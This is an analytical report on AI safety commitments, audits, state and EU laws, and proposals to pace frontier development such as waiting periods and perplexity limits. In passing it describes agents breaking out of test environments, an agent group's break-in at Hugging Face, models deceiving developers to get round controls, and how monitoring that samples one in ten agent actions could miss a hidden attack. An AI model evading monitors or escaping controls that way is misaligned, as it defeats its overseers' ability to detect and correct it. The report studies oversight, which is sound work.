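The reviews seem to disagree most about OpenAI, which scored 83 per cent on the White House commitments and got a C in the index. Most of this difference probably comes from the criteria. The White House list doesn't include a promise to limit capabilities, so a company could earn full marks on it without promising to hold back a model. The index also grades safety frameworks and existential safety. Wang and colleagues mostly checked whether something existed, while the index's reviewers judged how good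 it was.

OpenAI's conduct may also have contributed to the difference. It narrowed its framework in April 2025, after the first study's evidence cutoff but before the index's. We can't tell from the two results how much this mattered, because the criteria changed along with the date. Scoring the same 30 indicators again on newer evidence would separate the effect of the criteria from that of the date, at least for what companies disclose.

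Comparing successive editions of the index comes closer to such a test. Between the last two, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh. A company can rise in rank without improving if those above it get worse, but the institute also says that Meta improved and xAI deteriorated. xAI's failing grade supports the claim about xAI.

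## Audits, regulators and penalties

Reviewers who work from published documents can spot a missing report, but they can't tell whether staff followed a safety procedure on a given day. Checking that requires someone with access to the company's records, and enforcing it requires someone able to act on the findings. The 2023 and 2024 agreements provided for neither. The White House text named no auditor and set no penalty. The Seoul signatories promised to hold themselves accountable through "internal accountability and governance frameworks", according to AGORA's copy of the text. A company that broke its commitments risked bad publicity and perhaps the displeasure of the government that had sponsored the agreement.

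### The 2023 commitments after the change of government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, backed part of the 2023 commitments with a legal duty to report. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs, red-teaming results and protection of model weights. Officials could therefore have noticed if a company had stopped testing. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025.

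Rescinding the order didn't cancel the companies' promises, which were separate from it. Under their own terms, the promises last until regulation covers the same issues. Congress has passed no such regulation, so they still stand. But the administration that negotiated them has left office, and no federal office is known to have taken over asking companies what they have done to keep them.

The companies have not disowned the White House commitments. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed a list of its commitments from its website, and Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them. In June 2026 OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* still listed them among the existing foundations for a federal law, stating that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments". Developers did adopt the commitments in 2023, but that is not evidence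 that they were still keeping them three years later.

### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord was the first of these American agreements to include an auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits".

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
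2. An internal checking team. Its job is to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

If an agent breaks out of a test environment and the monitoring system misses it, the internal team should notice the gap in monitoring. If the team doesn't, the auditor should, and the board committee should then make the company close the gap. This improves on the earlier agreements because an engineer's warning can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

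But every step takes place inside the company or under a contract with it. The Accord doesn't require the auditor to publish anything or the committee to tell the government what it learns. It gives the auditor no power to hold back a model and sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

The signatories also did not agree to a shared, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Until their regular meetings produce common standards, each company chooses its auditor and what the auditor measures.

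The phrase "operating as intended" makes this more serious, because the Accord requires auditors to check only whether controls work as designed. If a company designs its monitoring to review one in ten of its agents' actions, it passes as long as the system does so, even though an attack hidden among the other nine would go unnoticed. An auditor could point out that one in ten is too few, but the Accord doesn't require it.

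The same vagueness makes a breach hard to identify. If a signatory's model hacks into another organisation, the company's controls have plainly failed. The company could still say that it had robust controls and that it found and fixed the fault, which is what the four layers are for. A second break-in by the same route would be harder to defend.

The board committee's independence also depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he could vote out directors who insisted on an expensive delay. Zuckerberg called the Accord a "significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended.

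President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

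### The dates set in December

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They set some on 3 December 2026, when they met the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had created in October to coordinate federal policy. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. The table uses the White House's statement, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

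| Step | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

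The first three are commitments and the last is only an aim, so a company whose board committee hasn't met by the end of January will have missed a target but not broken a commitment.

None of the four steps is a completed audit. By the end of December, companies only have to announce a process for introducing controls, which a company could do with a short plan. The auditors start a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may have little to test against at first. If a board committee meets on the last permitted day, it will be reviewing compliance with standards that the company may have finished that week.

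Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems right, because the deadlines make parts of the Accord checkable. On 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired. A company could refuse to answer without breaking the Accord, but the refusal would be hard to explain.

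*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the officials adopted a charter on 15 October and had 120 days to study how the government should handle AI. They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, which will cover "model control and accountability" along with cyber and biological risks. The 120 days end in February 2027, shortly after the companies' January deadlines, so the officials could take any missed deadlines into account.

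### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, in an essay that also proposed legislation, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as staff make them, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees the records the company has kept.

Anthropic's first partner is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Under the arrangement described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*, the evaluators can follow a model through training, talk to staff, examine how Anthropic decides to build and release models, and check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. They can also report incidents and inform the public about risks. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind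 of evaluation.

| | The Accord's outside auditor | Anthropic's embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Not specified | Comparable to an employee's |
| Main question | Whether controls operate as intended | How the company operates and whether it keeps its safety commitments |
| Reports to | The board committee | The public as well, within limits not yet settled |
| Paid by | Not specified | Anthropic for now, in Accenture's case |
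| Power to stop a release | None | None announced |

The Accord asks for an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic could probably use the same firm for both jobs.

Reviewers with inside access can find faults that no one could discover by reading a system card, such as the gap in OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood Research found in their pilot review.

The weak point is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Even if its fee doesn't depend on the results, an evaluator may worry that publishing embarrassing findings will lose it the next contract. Anthropic accepts that this arrangement should be temporary and would prefer the money to come from the state or from a pool. If several companies paid into a pool and a third party chose the evaluators, no single company could replace an evaluator for criticizing it.

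AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, sets out what more than 100 researchers and practitioners think independence requires. Evaluators should have "full editorial control" over their findings and be open about their methods and the access they received. A company should also embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. The signatories would exclude an evaluator that has other significant business with the company it assesses.

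Accenture may not meet that last condition. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell Claude to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. A damaging report on Claude's safety could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Its evaluators may still report candidly, and Faculty may be well separated from the consultants who sell Claude, but a reader of a favourable report would have reason to want a second opinion.

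Anthropic has been discussing a pilot with METR and other non-profits, which would fund their own work. That would remove the financial tie to Anthropic, although a non-profit can probably afford far fewer staff than Accenture. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the field has no established standards on access, reporting or funding. The same article says Anthropic expected to announce more partnerships within weeks. Neither METR's participation nor the name of any embedded evaluator at OpenAI has been confirmed. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

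Anthropic has good reason to keep some of an evaluator's findings private, such as a working jailbreak or how its security is set up. If it can also overrule the evaluator and remove a finding that it missed its own threshold, the public will learn little more than it does from a system card. A rule that evaluators may always publish their conclusions, with only the dangerous details removed, would solve most of this problem.

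### When a broken promise is deceptive

A company's voluntary promise can have legal consequences in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has often used this rule against companies that broke their privacy policies.

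The FTC usually responds to a first offence with an order that tells the company to stop and lets the agency supervise it for years. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and settled the case with such an order in 2012. It later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for the violation.

The rule suits some AI safety promises much better than others.

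- "We tested this model for biological risks before release" is a claim about the past. If it is false, the FTC could have a good case.
- "We will work toward sharing information" is almost impossible to prove false, because a single meeting might count.
- "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" concerns the future. It could be deceptive if the company never meant it, or kept advertising the promise after dropping it. Anthropic published its new policy when it changed its old pledge, which makes such a case harder.

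The agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank choosing a model may well care whether the model can escape its controls, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may never have heard of the Seoul commitments.

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. It isn't known whether the agency is examining the joint commitments. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so its investigation could reveal more than any promise of transparency has.

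The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring. He helps lead the body that oversees the Accord while his agency investigates some of the companies that signed it. That gives the companies a reason to take the December dates seriously, but it could also make the agency reluctant to discredit an agreement its chairman helps promote.

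Investors have a separate claim if a company misleads them when it sells shares. This matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell theirs. Crowell & Moring add that an advisory committee has recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, make companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. Such a rule would let outsiders see whether the Accord's board committees do any oversight.

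### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to making the Seoul promise law in the United States. It requires large developers of frontier models, defined by computing power and revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in Anthropic's compliance document match the law's definition of a catastrophe.

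Several other promises became duties at the same time. A company must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be hard to defend, although the law exempts access given mainly for evaluation, and a company might argue that an "experimental" release qualifies. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the 2023 commitments largely left out. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Their reports may be the most practical way for a regulator to learn of a breach, because the state has no inspectors inside the companies.

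Under SB 53, the state enforces whatever the company has written, but the law doesn't require a stop clause. As under the Seoul text, the company can raise a threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons, which SB 53 requires within 30 days.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards in its own framework. Before 2026, such a release would only have broken a promise. OpenAI's defence, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, shows how hard the law is to use. If a regulator accepted it, companies would learn that an unclear framework is safer than a clear one. No penalty is confirmed in this case.

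Incident reporting under SB 53 has a different gap, because most of the categories that companies must report involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This helps explain why the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, fell below the state's threshold.

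### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. Its main addition is a 72-hour deadline for companies to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

The New York legislature had passed a stronger version in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with the state judging what was unreasonable. This would have written the stop clause into law for releasing models, but not for developing them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes, and the final law did not include the ban.

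Crowell & Moring report that Illinois law requires safety audits, which the Accord's signatories have promised voluntarily. California passed laws in autumn 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. The two measures complement each other because an audit is more credible when someone has checked the auditor. If other states adopted both, they would supply some of the common standard that the Accord lacks.

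### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to all of these developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

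Signatories write a framework, notify the EU's AI Office of it and decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable, which closely resembles the stop clause. As with the Seoul commitments, the company makes the first judgement, but the AI Office can ask for the evidence and disagree.

The code also goes beyond the Seoul text on outside testing. Companies must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Most of this information goes to the AI Office and isn't made public, so the public may not learn of a breach that the regulator knows about.

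### What a breach costs

| Law | Earlier promise that it makes a duty | Enforced by | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on deception | None in particular, but public claims must be true | FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for violating it |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework; report on new models | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
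| EU AI Act | Assess severe risks and keep them acceptable; protect weights | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

An example with invented numbers shows how much these amounts differ. A company earns $20 billion a year. Its framework requires another 30 days of safety work on a new model that would bring in $10 million a day. The company would gain $300 million by skipping the work.

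In California, the company could be fined at most $1 million per violation, or about two and a half hours of sales from the new model. Even if it were certain to be fined for one violation, it would still gain $299 million. The state would have to prove 300 violations to cancel the $300 million gain. In the EU, the maximum fine would be $600 million, so the company would do better to obey if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was more than 1 in 2.

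The maximum fine in California is a thousandth of what Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation, so for a large developer, the value of the state laws probably lies in the information they bring out and the embarrassment of breaking them. Lawsuits, lost customers and the company's own wish to avoid a disaster could all matter more than a state fine. A finding by California's attorney general could also help other plaintiffs.

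The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, which no American body in the table can do. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how readily it would use this power.

### Whether the rules should stay voluntary

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that such rules can keep up with the technology, and the response to the break-ins of 2026 is a good example. California's 2025 definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack a year later. The Accord explicitly named unauthorised access within three months of that attack. A state legislature would have needed a new bill, a vote and probably a transition period to make the same change.

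A voluntary agreement's speed advantage over a law is smaller when measured from signature to action. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later. The companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, and their first deadline falls 93 days later. A voluntary agreement saves the time a bill spends in the legislature. For New York's law, that process took much of 2025 and weakened the text.

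The Accord's flexibility also makes it easier to weaken. The companies and the White House set the December dates at one meeting and could move them at another. A future president could lose interest in the Accord, as happened with the 2023 commitments. And it applies only to companies that signed it, whereas a law could also cover those that didn't.

Letting companies choose their promises and having the state enforce them penalises the companies that promise most. Under SB 53, a developer that commits to a precise test and misses it has broken the law, while a rival that promised only "appropriate" measures has not. The first company therefore has a reason to make vaguer commitments next time. A law can prevent this by setting a minimum that applies however vague a company's framework is, as the first New York bill did for releases. But legislators would then have to decide what counts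 as unreasonable risk, which the companies themselves say they can't yet measure well.

Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management, governance rules and independent evaluation, and so make much of the Accord compulsory. The White House (2026) has proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. If Congress adopted only the White House proposal, a company that ignored its own safety framework could escape even California's $1 million fine, and federal enforcement would depend mainly on whether the FTC could prove that the company had deceived its customers.

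## Proposals and promises to limit the pace of AI development

None of these laws and agreements limits how fast capability may grow. A limit on pace would apply at every level of capability, whereas a stop clause only restricts the level models may reach, however quickly they reach it.

Suppose the best model scores 100 on an agreed test. A stop clause might forbid models that score 150 or more unless they have adequate safeguards, while a pace limit might let the top score rise by at most 10 points a year.

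- Under the stop clause, a company can go from 100 to 149 in a month. It then has to wait until its safeguards are ready, however long that takes.
- Under the pace limit, it needs five years to reach 150. It can then carry on to 160 even if its safeguards are poor.

A pace limit therefore gives everyone time to prepare but doesn't make anyone use it.

People also use "pacing" more loosely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed". That definition includes rules that hold companies at a threshold until their safeguards are ready. Several of the 2026 proposals are rules of this kind, so they are closer to a shared commitment to stop at a threshold than to a limit on the speed of development.

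### The idea before September 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise would slow the field only indirectly, by removing one competitor, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified.

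In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but no leading company announced such a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought the idea had made little sense at the time. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from the extra time.

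Two months after the letter, OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", with a new organisation to back the agreement. It did not specify the rate.

Limiting the pace of AI development came up again in 2026, when companies began to report that AI was speeding up their own research. In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. Scientific American found that the proposal gave few specifics, although Anthropic cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said all the leading companies would have to take part.

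A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, but they did so as employees, which doesn't bind their companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

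On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies had shared safety standards. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra three days before he wrote this.

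### Amodei's September essay and who endorsed it

Amodei published his essay six days after Pachocki's and gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown how a group of agents could behave, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

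Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

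The leaders of the other companies supported different amounts of this.

- Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators but didn't commit OpenAI to any particular rate or delay.
- Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported. The post contained no promise about xAI.
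- Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body in July. In a comment on the employees' statement, the Google researcher Stephanie Chan counted him among the leaders who had publicly supported "the ability to slow down". That is weaker than supporting a slowdown, and he isn't confirmed to have endorsed Amodei's plan.
- Mark Zuckerberg endorsed none of it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost critical of Amodei, paraphrases him as telling the companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel.

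So two of the four agreed in public that the frontier needed pacing, and neither of them said how much slower it should go.

### A waiting period for new models

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), was more specific and set out five principles for legislation. Three of these, covering risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators, would govern how companies behave. The other two concern the pace of development.

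One proposal is a legal waiting period. A company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future frontier models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that summarises the principles in some detail, adds that an agency could lengthen the period substantially and that there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.

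The wait is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement. Otherwise, a new model can start writing code and running experiments for its successor on the day it is finished, and the successor can do the same sooner and better. The wait gives staff two or three months to study the new model before it does this work, while older models continue to help with research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

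Under the other principle, a government agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power. The approach amounts to a stop clause in which a regulator, instead of the company, judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

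### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the one it recommends. During the 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on more capable successors, though safety work is exempt. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

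The company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has separately paused the general release of new frontier models.

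Outsiders can't easily check these unilateral actions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, and Amodei's essay names nobody to check compliance with the 14 days.

The delay has some corroboration. Anthropic had already disclosed it in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, as a delay of "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The earlier disclosure also makes the November announcement less of a new sacrifice than it appeared. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic told investors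 in the prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

The best outside evidence that Anthropic's AI development is speeding up comes from METR, which studied the company between 12 August and 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

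### How much a wait would slow things down

A company that takes 120 days to build each generation of models would complete about 3.0 generations a year (365 ÷ 120). Adding a 14-day wait to each cycle would cut this to 2.7 (365 ÷ 134), and a 90-day wait would cut it to 1.7 (365 ÷ 210).

This assumes that the whole wait is added to the cycle because work on the next model can't proceed until the company is allowed to use the new one for it. In practice, staff could prepare data, build computing clusters or use the older model in the meantime. If half of a 90-day wait overlapped with useful work, the cycle would take 165 days and the company would complete 2.2 generations a year.

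The effect also depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes, which AI may shorten. The table shows generations per year, again assuming that the wait adds its full length to the cycle.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

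If AI cut the time to build a model from 120 days to 30, a company with a 90-day wait would still complete only 3.0 generations a year, as many as it does now without a wait. With a 14-day wait, it would complete 8.3. However quickly a company could build models, it could never complete more than about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. So Anthropic's current rule would do little to contain the runaway process that Amodei describes, although it does establish the procedure, and the wait could be lengthened.

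Unlike the waiting rule, the six-week delay to pretraining happens only once. It is as long as three 14-day waits, so on these numbers it delays Anthropic about as much as the waiting rule does in a year. After that, the company returns to its old speed.

A waiting period between model generations does not limit how much better each generation is. A company allowed fewer generations has a reason to make each improvement larger, for instance by training longer before declaring a model finished. It could also make many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly more capable". To prevent either, a regulator would have to measure how much more capable one model is than another.

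### OpenAI's proposal to measure progress with perplexity

Pachocki had suggested such a measure eight days before Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training.

A model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. To score it, take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next (p₁, p₂ and so on, for n tokens) and average the logarithms:

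log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower scores are better.

In a passage of four tokens, Model A gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4, or 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.8. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a random choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Model B gave every correct token a probability of 1/2. Its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so it is the better predictor.

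OpenAI's models cover a similar range on the company's own test, which uses its internal code. The perplexities in the table are calculated from the published log-perplexities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
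| A later model tested on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Original results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so companies should expect more surprises as the score falls. He wants them to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He set no figure or date for the limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) adds that he expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but hasn't proposed that range as the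 limit.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor the models. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

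Most of those details are missing. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. But it didn't say what evidence would show that control was at risk, so nobody could tell when the commitment required it to stop. OpenAI also tied its limits to levels of capability, so a company that met the monitoring requirement early could move to the next threshold as fast as it liked.

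### What perplexity misses

Pachocki lists four problems with the measure himself.

- Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
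- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because text is never completely predictable. Near that floor, small gains in perplexity will go with larger leaps in intelligence.

The biggest weakness of such a limit would be that the score misses much of the progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A cap slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years, including its first reasoning models. The lowest possible score is also unknown, which is a problem because evenly spaced limits would allow a bigger jump in ability each time.

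Comparing models from different companies looks like an easier problem. Microsoft has published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. It could make this comparison because it has access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies could report errors per byte of text, so that differences in their tokens would not matter, though they would still need shared test data.

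Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but a company close to a formal limit would benefit from a worse score. It could get one by testing its model on text unlike its training data, so an outside body would probably have to choose the text and run the test.

Even so, publishing these figures gave OpenAI's rivals real information about its progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to do so, but he thinks securities law may make that difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

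### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, as the earlier payoff table shows. On the assumptions above, Anthropic would spend 38 days a year waiting under its 14-day rule while its American rivals carried on. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei proposes a law that would impose the same wait on all of these companies.

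However, an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei himself wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a 90-day wait for every 120 days of building, an American company would spend about 156 days a year waiting. If Chinese companies didn't slow down, a six-month lead would disappear in about 14 months and a 12-month lead in a little over two years. With a 14-day wait, the six-month lead would last almost five years.

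Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports export controls and three bills on advanced chips. The calculation above may also be too pessimistic, because some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. But the objection gets stronger as the wait gets longer, so a wait long enough to contain a runaway process would require either a large lead or an agreement with China.

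### Whether the rules would favour incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier companies let incumbents write the terms and then shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government testing, embedded evaluators and a 90-day wait, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money.

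Hot Air quotes Amodei's reply that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". That protects small developers but not a company about to join the frontier group.

The waiting period seems less open to this criticism than the testing and evaluation requirements. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's rule does, it would slow the leader but let a company that was still catching up use its best model immediately.

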